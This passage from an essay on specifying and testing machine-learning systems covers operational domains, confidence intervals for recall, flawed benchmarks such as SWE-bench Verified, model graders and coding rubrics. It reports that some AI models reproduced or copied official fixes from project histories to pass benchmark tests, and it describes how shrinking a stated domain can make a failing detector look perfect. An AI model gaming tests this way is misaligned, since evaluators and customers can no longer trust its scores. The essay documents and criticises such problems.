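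The brief does not set final measures or acceptable values. To complete it, the company might place some plainly unsuitable applicants at the top of the ranking during a trial and require staff to reject at least nine out of ten of them. Someone would then have to justify that figure. The procedure is useful earlier than Berry's thresholds, when the parties do not yet know what to measure.

The rail company is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues say the method still needs to be tested in real deployments. Nobody knows yet whether two teams would write similar briefs for the same company, or whether a brief would change anyone's decision. Holmes and colleagues also warn that many organisations lack the necessary skills and that their internal documents are often incomplete or out of date.

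### Searching a simulator for failures

People can describe only the context they think of, so Bennaceur and colleagues try to uncover missing parts by making the system fail. Their framework, REAL, treats the domain as a space of scenarios D(θ), where θ stands for settings such as the weather and a pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. A formal grammar defines the possible combinations. A program generates scenarios from the grammar, runs them in a simulator, and then generates more, favouring those that break the requirement.

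A failure is a scenario in which the system S does not meet the requirement R:

D(θ), S ⊭ R.

The engineers pass a failure on for analysis only if its scenario is physically plausible and within the intended use. They group these failures by cause and decide whether to improve the system, state the requirement more precisely, or make a limit of the domain explicit. Then they search again.

Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on the simulated car from the first section, whose camera model, YOLOv5s, was trained on a general collection of photographs. The car consistently failed to brake for children. With fog set to 50 percent, it again detected none of the children and sometimes detected adults late. They then tried several repairs.

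| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger camera model | Score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking at short distances continued |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training with 50 labelled failures | Hardly any improvement |
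| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

A thousand suitable examples clearly helped far more than fifty, but the perfect scores are less certain. The original fog test had only five runs for each kind of pedestrian, and a car that brakes in time 70 percent of the time would pass all five about one time in six. The extra training images also came from the same simulator as the tests, so they may not help as much with real children. A car that starts braking at 30 percent confidence will probably also brake unnecessarily more often, but Bennaceur and colleagues don't report how often.

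The paper attributes the larger model's late braking to its slower processing, which took 1.6 milliseconds longer per image. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about two centimetres in that time, so the late braking probably had another cause as well.

The experiment shows that the steps of REAL can be carried out and that they lead engineers to state assumptions about visibility that they had left out. It did not compare REAL with another method, so it does not show that REAL works better. No real stakeholders took part, so nobody outside the research team judged which failures were tolerable.

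### Shrinking the domain until the system passes

Changing the domain takes the least work of the three kinds of revision, because nobody has to retrain or rebuild anything. It is also the easiest to abuse, because if engineers may add any assumption to D, they can make any system meet any requirement by assuming that the inputs it gets wrong will never occur.

This could happen even with assumptions that sound sensible. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 200 stop signs. Six of the misses are among 30 signs photographed at dusk, and the other four are among 20 daytime signs half hidden by branches.

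| Stated domain | Signs in the domain | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| Not at dusk | 170 | 4 | 97.6% |
| Not at dusk, no half-hidden signs | 150 | 0 | 100% |

The detector has not improved, but its reported recall is now perfect. REAL's check for valid scenarios does not prevent this by itself, because changing the domain also changes which failures count as valid. Bennaceur and colleagues kept 50 percent fog in the domain as a plausible condition and excluded extreme fog. That seems reasonable, but they do not say how often either level of fog occurs where the car would drive.

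One safeguard is to allow only exclusions that somebody can enforce. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, the system around a learned model has to ensure that the model receives only inputs from its defined domain. A car can measure the light and turn off self-driving at dusk, so excluding dusk really limits the car's use. But it would have to detect half-hidden signs before it could avoid them, so excluding those signs only leaves the failures uncounted. Small children can't be excluded either, since no carmaker can keep them off the street, but a clinic can easily avoid using a cancer model on patients under 18.

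Customers can also require a minimum domain size. Otherwise, a car could have an excellent record only because it is restricted to easy conditions, such as sunny mornings with little traffic. Suppose the detector must be usable for at least 90 percent of the signs on its routes. Excluding dusk would leave only 85 percent, so the supplier would have to improve the detector or negotiate openly for a less useful product.

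The parties can agree on the domain before the test, using weather records and traffic counts, and treat any later change as a new specification that needs a reason and the customer's consent. After such a change they also need new test images, because they chose the new boundary in response to failures on the old ones. The people who will have to cope outside the domain should also have a say, such as the driver who gets the hardest part of the task when the car hands over control at dusk.

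### Noticing that the context has changed

A new camera, a redesigned sign, a change in prevalence or a cut in the number of vetters may mean that a system's acceptance is no longer valid. Stating the limits of the context helps only if someone can tell when the system is operating outside them.

Some changes show up without any labelled images. With recall r, false-alarm rate a and prevalence p, the share of images that a system returns is

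share returned = rp + a(1 − p).

For the collector, this share is 40 percent at a prevalence of 20 percent and about 28 percent at a prevalence of 2 percent. If it fell from 40 to 28 percent, the engineers would therefore have reason to suspect that signs had become rarer. But the share would fall by the same amount if prevalence stayed at 20 percent and a dirty lens reduced recall from 95 to 33 percent. The collector would then miss about two thirds of the signs, whereas a fall in prevalence might be harmless.

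More generally, unlabelled data cannot reveal a model's performance after an arbitrary change without assumptions about the change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) points this out while presenting a tool that estimates a model's performance from its confidence in its answers, and recommends checking a small labelled sample after severe changes. In the collector's case, checking 100 returned images would be enough to choose between the two explanations, because about seven would contain a sign if signs had become rare, and about 24 would if the lens were dirty. The document should therefore specify who checks such a sample, how often, and which result suspends use of the system.

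### Whether the description can ever be complete

Wiesbrock accepts that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. Searching a simulator does not solve this problem, because the program varies only the settings that somebody has put into the grammar. Bennaceur and colleagues mention a dog running into the road and a pedestrian falling as cases that would need an extension. They do not claim that REAL finds every failure or that the cycle of revisions must end.

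A description has to include only what could change the decision. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the conditions into finer classes until the system is likely to fail equally often throughout each class. If a detector misses signs as often on Mondays as on Tuesdays, the description can leave out the day of the week. But engineers can compare failure rates only for differences they have thought of, and Wiesbrock concedes that it is hardly possible to apply the rule systematically. A description that is detailed enough for one detector may also be too coarse for a newer model or another supplier's detector, which may be sensitive to something that made no difference to the first.

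Ordinary software has the same weakness, as the Lufthansa crash on a wet runway showed. The parties can at least agree in advance on how to treat conditions that the document does not mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which include only the listed conditions, from permissive ones, which include everything except the listed exclusions. If nobody thought of dogs, a dog on the road is outside a restrictive domain and inside a permissive one. The supplier who accepts a permissive definition has therefore promised that the car will handle dogs, although nobody tested this. Under a restrictive definition, the car should not be driving itself when a dog appears, but that protects the dog only if the car can recognise something that its engineers never considered.

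## What passing the test does and does not show

Even if a specification covers every condition that matters, a test can only estimate whether the system meets its thresholds, because the thresholds apply to all the inputs the system will receive and testers see only some of them. Berry's collector found 190 of 200 stop signs, a recall of 95 percent. With 200 other signs from the same store, it might have found 186 or 194. The tester therefore needs to know which values of the true recall are compatible with the result.

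One standard way to calculate this range is the Wilson interval. If a system finds a share r of n signs, the two ends of the interval are

[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 190 of 200, the interval is from about 91 to 97.3 percent. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true recall.

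The collector almost certainly misses a recall threshold of 99 percent and very probably meets one of 90 percent, but 200 signs are too few to tell whether it meets one of 95 percent. The 800 images without a sign do not help, because recall is measured only on images that contain one.

### How many signs a test needs

Suppose a customer wants 95 percent confidence that a detector's recall is at least 99 percent. A detector with a recall of exactly 99 percent finds n signs in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent when n is 299. A test with 299 signs and no misses is therefore enough. To get 299 signs, the engineers need about 1,500 images at a prevalence of 20 percent and about 15,000 at 2 percent.

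A test that allows no misses often rejects good detectors. A detector that finds 99.9 percent of signs would miss at least one of the 299 about a quarter of the time. The customer can allow a few misses and keep the same confidence by testing on more signs.

| Signs in the test | Misses allowed | Images needed at 20% prevalence | Chance of passing if true recall is 99.5% | Chance of passing if true recall is 99.9% |
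|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | about 1,500 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | about 2,400 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | about 3,100 | 39% | 97% |
| 1,049 | 5 | about 5,200 | 57% | over 99% |

A detector with a true recall of 99 percent or less has at most a 5 percent chance of passing any of these tests. A supplier whose detector is only slightly better than the threshold needs a large test to prove it, so the parties should agree on the size of the test as well as the threshold.

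### A rule with three outcomes

The specification can turn the interval into a decision rule before anyone sees the results:

- Accept the system if the whole interval is at or above the threshold.
- Reject it if the whole interval is below the threshold.
- Otherwise, collect more data.

The tumour system from the first section found 90 of 100 tumours. It seems to meet a requirement of 90 percent recall, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall is about 83 to 94 percent, so the hospital should collect more scans. If the specification allows only pass or fail, a tester could easily mistake missing evidence for failure.

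Collecting more data and checking again gives a bad system another chance to pass. With 95 percent intervals, a system just below the threshold has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing any one check, and up to a 12.5 percent chance of passing at least one of five. If the specification allows five checks, it can require 99 percent intervals, which bring the total chance back to about 2.5 percent. Engineers who retrain a system on the signs it missed need new signs for the next test.

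If a system's true recall equals the threshold, the test could remain inconclusive however much data the testers collect. The specification therefore needs a maximum sample size and a default verdict, which can be justified by how the system will be used. A detector for a self-driving car should be rejected if the test is inconclusive, because the people on the road bear the risk. A customer who only wants a system to collect training images might accept it after the same result.

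This rule also settles some of the borderline cases where Berry wants engineering judgement. A system that just misses its threshold on 200 signs may be clearly above or below it on 2,000.

### A million examples in 130 seconds

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a project in which they were not, and in which the specification also failed in several other ways. One developer tried to build a program that labels patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, as critical, urgent or routine. No clinician took part, no patient has used the program, and Bayizere does not present any of the results as evidence that a model works.

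The specification required at least a million unique examples. A generator produced them in 130 seconds by combining 184 short phrases with interchangeable openings, time expressions and closing lines. A Kinyarwanda speaker later read the phrases and found them grammatical but not what a patient would say. Bayizere then built a new collection of 330,000 messages from 165 phrases. One sentence about a fever and a rash appears in 446 versions, all with the same label.

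The same specification contained nine quality checks, and the generated examples failed at least four of them. One check required 3,000 distinct phrases per language, and another allowed no more than 50 examples per phrase. Bayizere had 165 phrases and needed 2,835 more to pass the first check. Reaching a million examples without exceeding 50 per phrase would require 20,000 phrases in total. At two to three minutes per phrase, the missing 19,835 would take a clinician about 660 to 990 hours.

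The specification could catch this failure, but only once somebody ran the other checks. The requirement for a million examples used the wrong measure, because a computer can generate examples with very little computation. Bayizere argues that the number of phrases affects a model far more than the number of examples. This is plausible but untested here. Bayizere designed an experiment to compare the two, but it produced no result because the laptop restarted during the first training run.

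### Nine sentences in 17,942 rows

The test set had the same weakness. The generator had built its 17,942 messages from only nine sentences: four critical, four urgent and one routine. The versions of each sentence differ so little that the test effectively contains only four critical cases. One model labelled 85 percent of the 8,962 critical messages correctly. Treating those messages as independent gives a Wilson interval of 84.3 to 85.8 percent, which is too narrow. Even if a model labelled every version of all four critical sentences correctly, the tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its recall on critical sentences is at least 47 percent.

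Bayizere's testing program counts sentences instead of messages, and it does not report a result when there are too few. The number needed depends on the model's true recall. To have an 80 percent chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that critical recall is at least 91 percent, a tester needs 145 critical sentences if the true recall is 97 percent, 365 if it is 95 percent, and 1,535 if it is 93 percent.

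Specifying a minimum number of independent cases, and defining what counts as independent, would have prevented the problem. Berry's list of what a specification should contain includes neither. The definition also matters for stop signs, because a thousand frames from one drive past the same sign show only one sign.

An earlier test set was even less useful. Every one of its 114,321 messages used a phrase that also appeared in the training data, so a model could do well by memorizing phrases. A field in the project's records showed this from the start, but nobody read it. People did read two other fields, which correctly showed that no complete message appeared in both the training and test sets and that the two sets shared no family of phrases. A specification that banned shared phrases would have helped only if a program enforced the ban.

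### The rule that passed the worse model

Bayizere at first accepted any model that found at least 95 percent of the critical messages, because overlooking a critical patient is the worst error. Of three trained models, one met this rule but also labelled almost every urgent message as critical. Another failed the rule even though it was better at separating critical messages from urgent ones.

| | Model that passed | Model that failed |
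|---|---|---|
| Recall on critical messages | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| Recall on urgent messages | 0.8% | 49.6% |
| Precision on critical messages | 53.4% | 66.3% |
| F1, averaged over the three classes | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The replacement rule has three conditions, and a model must meet all of them:

- Recall on critical messages must be at least 95 percent.
- The average F1 over the three classes must be above 2/3. F1 combines recall and precision with equal weight. A model that never recognises one class scores zero on it, so its average cannot be above 2/3 even if it is perfect on the other two.
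- Precision on critical messages must be at least 10 percentage points above the precision that a program would get by labelling every critical and urgent message critical.

In this test set, 8,962 of the 16,755 critical and urgent messages were critical, so merging the two classes gives a precision of 53.5 percent. The model that passed the old rule had slightly lower precision than that. Under the new rule, it fails the conditions on F1 and precision, and the other model fails the condition on recall.

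The new rule can still pass a poor classifier. An average F1 of 0.672 passes even if one class scores only 0.016, so a minimum recall for urgent messages would be simpler and stricter. The precision condition is also weak where critical cases are rare. If one in ten of the critical and urgent messages were critical, merging the two classes would give a precision of 10 percent. With its margin of 10 points, the rule would then require only 20 percent, and four out of five critical labels could be wrong. Bayizere calls this margin a placeholder for a clinical judgement that nobody has made.

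Berry's kind of specification would probably have exposed the fault in the original rule, because it states how important recall is compared with precision and what happens to the output. Here the program puts critical patients at the front of the queue. If it puts nearly all urgent patients there too, staff can no longer use its output to decide whom to see first.

Bayizere admits that none of the numbers in the requirements document had a stated source. The document required a critical recall of 91 percent, although the acceptance rule required 95, and it counted a missed critical case as ten times as bad as any other error. It also set response times that would require about 26 times the capacity of the one machine tested. A better specification would have given a reason for each number, such as a comparison of costs, which would have made the discrepancy between 91 and 95 percent hard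 to overlook.

Recall and precision on this test set could not have revealed two more failures, because the generated messages contained no capitals or typing errors. When Bayizere changed the capitalisation of 200 test messages, the model gave a different label to 31.5 percent of them. A single typing error changed the label for 21 percent. These rates are rough because the messages came from the same nine sentences, and Bayizere could not determine why the labels changed. The requirements lacked a description of how patients type and a partial specification that a typing error must not change the label.

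The other failure arose in packaging, which left a copy of a model without the files that convert text into its input format. The copy loaded without an error and returned normal-looking probabilities, although it could not recognise any words. To catch this, a specification must require the acceptance test to run on the program as delivered, not on the developer's copy.

### Tests that rejected correct fixes

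One person assigned all the labels in KinyaMed, and no clinician checked them. Even with thousands of independent sentences, a test would measure only how well a model agrees with that person. More data cannot correct wrong labels and can even make the verdict worse.

Suppose 1.5 percent of the images labelled "stop sign" do not contain one, and the required recall is 99 percent. A perfect detector scores 98.5 percent. On 1,000 such images, the confidence interval for its recall is 97.5 to 99.1 percent, which includes the required 99 percent, so the tester collects more data. On 10,000 images, the interval narrows to 98.2 to 98.7 percent, which is entirely below the requirement, so the tester confidently rejects the perfect detector.

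One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects that developers have used to compare AI models. The model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix without seeing the tests. The fix counts as correct if it passes all of them, so the tests serve as the gold set. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that tests in the original benchmark were often too specific or unrelated to the problem. To remove these cases, three software developers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 remained.

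The review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the code that a correct fix does not need | 35.5% |
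| Tests check for functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix fails if its author called the function something else. Another problem comes from a change that repaired three faults. Its description covers only one, but its tests check all three.

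The engineers examined only problems that o3 often failed, so 59.4 percent is not the error rate of the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the 500. That is well above the earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score at most 83.6 percent. A customer who required 90 percent would have to reject it, but might accept a model that had seen the official fixes during training. This risk was real, because OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the model's reasoning included an option that the tests required but that was introduced in a later version of the software. When prompted, models from three companies could reproduce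 the original fix or the exact description for some problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A separate audit by one developer, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 percent are unsolvable. Some tests also let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while an automated review found it in 4.1 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

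An audit of failures alone tends to find tests that are too strict. If a tester rechecks only the images a detector was marked wrong on and corrects the labels, the detector's score can only rise, and wrong answers that were marked right go unnoticed. A specification should require people to recheck a sample of passes as well as failures, and should state how many wrong answers the gold set may contain. Much of the repair to SWE-bench would be ordinary specification work, such as including a function name in the description when a fix must use it.

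### Equal on the test, different in use

Even a large, independent and correctly labelled test set may fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. Those models may behave differently on other data.

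"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a simple epidemic model to show how models that fit the same data can make different predictions. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give a rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But with the first pair of values, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, compared with about 15 percent with the second.

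D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained ResNet50 fifty times on the same images, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. On ordinary held-out images, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images barely helped predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

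D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but they calculated that chance was unlikely to explain the larger differences.

The cancer models that relied on the scanner number had a different fault. They learned a pattern that was in their training data, so retraining on the same data would probably produce it again. In the eye-disease example, the data and the test allow several different models, and the random seed determines which one the customer gets. Passing the test therefore supports accepting the trained model that was tested, not the procedure that produced it. If the supplier retrains the model, even with the same data and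 code, the customer needs to test it again.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating further requirements and checking each with a "stress test", such as a separate test for every type of camera. Results on one stress test were often poor predictors of results on another, so a model that works on pixelated images may still fail with a new camera. Meeting the extra requirements need not reduce accuracy on the standard test. A model that predicts kidney injury did just as well on that test after the researchers removed the time of day from its data.

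A specification that listed the operating conditions in its context information would catch many of these failures. A clinic that knows which camera it will use can require a test with that camera. It cannot do so for a camera that nobody has built yet, but the specification can require a new test before the clinic switches cameras.

The experiments are from 2020, but more recent work reports similar effects. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes variation between random seeds when comparing medical imaging models, which raises the evidence needed to show that one is better. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) finds that models with similar overall performance can give the same patient different risk estimates, and even different treatment recommendations, depending on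 the seed.

Models can also give different individual answers under ordinary conditions. Pairs of the fifty ResNet50 models disagreed on an average of 16 percent of the ordinary test images, although their accuracy was almost the same. No threshold for accuracy or recall would reveal this, because the models make about the same number of errors but on different images, so a specification needs another measure. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes training many models with different seeds, settings and samples of the data, keeping the accurate ones, and measuring how often they contradict each other about the same person. A hospital could then require a doctor to decide whenever equally accurate models disagree about a patient. It would still need a threshold for how much disagreement counts, and the models could all agree and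 be wrong.

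## Whether the account extends to tasks with many acceptable answers

Each of Berry's tasks comes with a set of candidates, and calculating recall and precision requires a list of the correct ones. Someone who asks a language model for a program, a report or advice has no such list, because the model writes something new each time and many texts would be acceptable. The list is not much needed where a machine can check any answer, as with a formal proof. Most writing has no such check, so evaluators need other measures.

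### One answer about a condo

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests AI agents on tax work, begins with a client called Anna. She had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. Up to $250,000 of her gain could be tax-free if she had lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates met this condition, but did not mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. If the sale were delayed past then, Anna could owe up to $37,500 at a tax rate of 15 percent.

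An evaluator could ask a tax adviser for a reference answer, use it as the gold set, and count the words that the agent's answer shares with it. Suppose the reference is "You can sell on either date, but you must sell by the end of August 2027." An answer with 2029 in place of 2027 shares 15 of the 16 words but is badly wrong. The answer "October and January both work. After August 2027 the tax break is gone" is right but shares only three. Measures that compare meanings instead of words would score the second answer more fairly, but they may still count a wrong year as a small difference. The research organisation RAND concludes that traditional automatic metrics fail on the kind of open-ended tasks that experts score with a rubric.

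People can also rate the answers, and their marks then replace the gold set. Anna would probably have given the agent a good mark, since it answered her question and she did not know about the deadline. A tax adviser would have marked it down. The specification must therefore state who the raters are and what they are rating. Holmes and colleagues warn that some evaluators borrow labels such as "helpfulness" from the training of models and treat them as self-evident, but Anna and the adviser could both apply that label honestly and disagree. Raters often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to give a mark. These choices only rank systems, unless one of the two answers comes from a human expert. In that case, a system that wins half of the comparisons has reached the human level in Berry's sense.

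A rubric is a list of conditions for a good answer, often with a weight for each. For Anna, it might require the answer to state that both dates qualify, explain the two-year condition and give the deadline. The author has to think of the deadline before seeing any answers. If the agent explained the condition, it met two of the three items and, with equal weights, scored 67 percent. It would have scored the same if it had given the deadline but not the explanation, though only omitting the deadline could cost Anna thousands of dollars. The author can address this by giving the deadline more weight or making it compulsory.

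The share of rubric items that an answer meets is a kind of recall, because it measures how much of the required content the answer includes. Such a list does not measure precision. A forty-page letter about every rule on selling homes would meet all three items, though Anna might never find the deadline in it. One remedy is to add items for what an answer must not contain. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, the freelancing platform Upwork had expert freelancers write between 5 and 20 criteria for each of 322 completed jobs and label each criterion critical, important, optional or "pitfall".

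A program can check single properties of an answer, such as whether the figures in a tax return add up. These checks are partial specifications, so an answer can pass them all and still be bad advice. If the grading requires every check to pass, an agent that gets one step of a long task wrong scores no better than one that did nothing. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, names this all-or-nothing grading as one of two main faults in the programs that grade OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks. Such grading hides progress from a researcher comparing models, but it may suit a client who has no use for a tax return with one wrong figure.

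### When a model does the grading

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model read the outputs and apply the rubric. Someone then has to check how well this judge grades. Scale AI describes how PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce AI research papers, compared several model judges' grades with those of human experts. The experts' grades were the gold set for the judge, which then graded the agents' work.

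Experts are a less certain standard for these tasks than for stop signs. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a page of research notes, reports that an automated grader agreed with experts on the quality of complex work 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. The grader, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, also matched the experts less closely when it assessed the work of capable OpenAI models.

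A judge's mistakes can shift a result a long way. Suppose half of a system's answers are acceptable, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the acceptable ones and 30 percent of the others. It will then report

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 percent.

Evaluators who have measured the judge's two rates on answers graded by people can work backwards from the reported figure:

(60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50 percent.

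This correction is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the system under test as it did when those rates were measured. The rates may differ if the judge favours models from its own maker. A specification that relies on a model judge therefore has to name the judge and its version, and require people to regrade a sample of its verdicts for each new system.

### Specifications that a computer runs

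Some developers keep their examples, rubrics and limits as files next to the program and have a computer run them after every change. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* calls this evaluation-led development and defines the specification as a set of evaluation examples D, measures m₁ to mₙ, and a limit τ for each measure. A configuration c is acceptable if

mⱼ(B(c), D) is within τⱼ, for every measure j,

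where B(c) is the behaviour of the configuration. The configuration includes the code, the data and the model. It also includes the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives, so a developer who changes one sentence of the prompt has a new configuration to test.

For a tax adviser, D might consist of 300 clients' questions, each with its own rubric. The limits might require at least 98 percent of the answers to give every relevant deadline and at most 1 percent to contain a false statement, at a cost of no more than 50 cents per answer. If a developer shortens the prompt to save money and the share of answers that give every relevant deadline drops to 93 percent, the computer rejects the change within minutes.

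This definition matches Berry's proposal except that it leaves out context. The context has influenced the choice of questions and limits, but the files need not record the reasons for them. An implementation must meet every limit, which makes the verdict definite, but a team that wants to trade one measure against another has to build the trade-off into a measure beforehand.

### What the prompt leaves out

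A system that writes code or gives advice works from a prompt containing what the user thought to ask for, but evaluators judge it by a separate rubric containing what the user needed.

In some tests the two are nearly the same. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a prompt from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The prompt asks an agent to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. It lists the cases the program must handle and the features it can omit. It also describes the hidden test, which requires the program to be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original.

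Few users write like that. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, intends FrontierCode to show how agents handle informal requests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version, whose task descriptions were a third as long as those of SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also received the project's general rules on testing and style. Version 2.0 gives more weight to what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated conditions that an agent can be expected to infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

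Hidden conditions also spoiled many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified, such as the one that required a function name missing from the description. A competent person could find the second bug by reading the neighbouring code, but could not guess an arbitrary name. To check whether people can work out a hidden condition, evaluators can give them the same prompt. Cognition's researchers solved a random subset of the tasks themselves to see whether the instructions were clear and the grading was fair.

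Longer prompts would not solve the problem for Anna. She could not ask about a deadline she had never heard of, and people pay advisers partly to find such things.

### Would the maintainer merge it?

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with the decisions of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a software project accepts, or "merges". Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing who had written them. Nearly all had passed the tests. METR estimates that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed. They rejected some changes for being badly written or ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking existing code or failing to solve the problem.

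The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68 percent of them. METR therefore treats 68 percent as the human baseline, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted has an adjusted score of 50. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate for model-written changes was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

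The merged human changes would have failed a requirement that maintainers accept 80 percent of changes, though a customer without the baseline might have thought that a modest requirement for a model. Berry's advice to measure people before choosing a threshold works as well here as for stop signs, but the baseline is rough. With 47 changes, its 95 percent interval runs from about 54 to 80 percent, and the adjusted score of 50 could be from 43 to 63. The maintainers were also judging old changes without the projects' usual automatic checks. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments.

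FrontierCode replaces the maintainer's verdict on each change with conditions that maintainers write in advance. More than 20 maintainers took part, and each spent over 40 hours on every task. Some conditions are "blockers", which a change must meet for a maintainer to merge it. The others concern qualities such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change receives the weighted share of the conditions it meets.

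The method of checking depends on the condition. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and a program checks whether the agent changed only the files it needed to. The agent's own tests are checked by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that always fails would pass this check, so the tests must also succeed on the repaired code. A language model judges style. When a correct solution uses different names from those in the tests, another model adapts the tests to it, which avoids the fault that SWE-bench Verified had with function names.

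One task described by Lu and colleagues asks for a function called LOG_WARNING that handles every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, the model Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but this solution fails a blocker condition. If somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will end up there. No test of the program's current output could reveal the problem, because the condition concerns changes nobody has made yet. Another programmer can still apply the condition once the maintainer has written it down.

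Lu and colleagues admit that designing a rubric is inherently subjective, since the maintainer decides which conditions are blockers and how much the others count. They have each rubric's author test it by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and then by writing a good solution unlike the reference to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it.

A score therefore belongs to one version of the rubric and the tasks, as these results from Cognition show.

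| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 ranked third of eight models on the old version and sixth on version 2.0. Version 2.0 has more blockers but also larger tasks, so these figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the stricter standard.

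In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0. This score is the share of changes that cleared every blocker multiplied by the average score of those changes, so it is not the share that maintainers would merge. Since that average cannot exceed 1, at least 49.1 percent of the changes cleared every blocker. If those changes scored 80 percent on average, the share would be about 61 percent. A customer who wants to know how often a maintainer would merge a change needs the pass rate, which Lu and colleagues reported separately for the first version.

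FrontierCode also has no pass mark for a model. It has detailed criteria for judging a single change but lets the customer decide how many unmergeable changes are tolerable. Outsiders struggle to judge the criteria because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, gives the rating "Not enough info".

### Work that Epoch would accept from an employee

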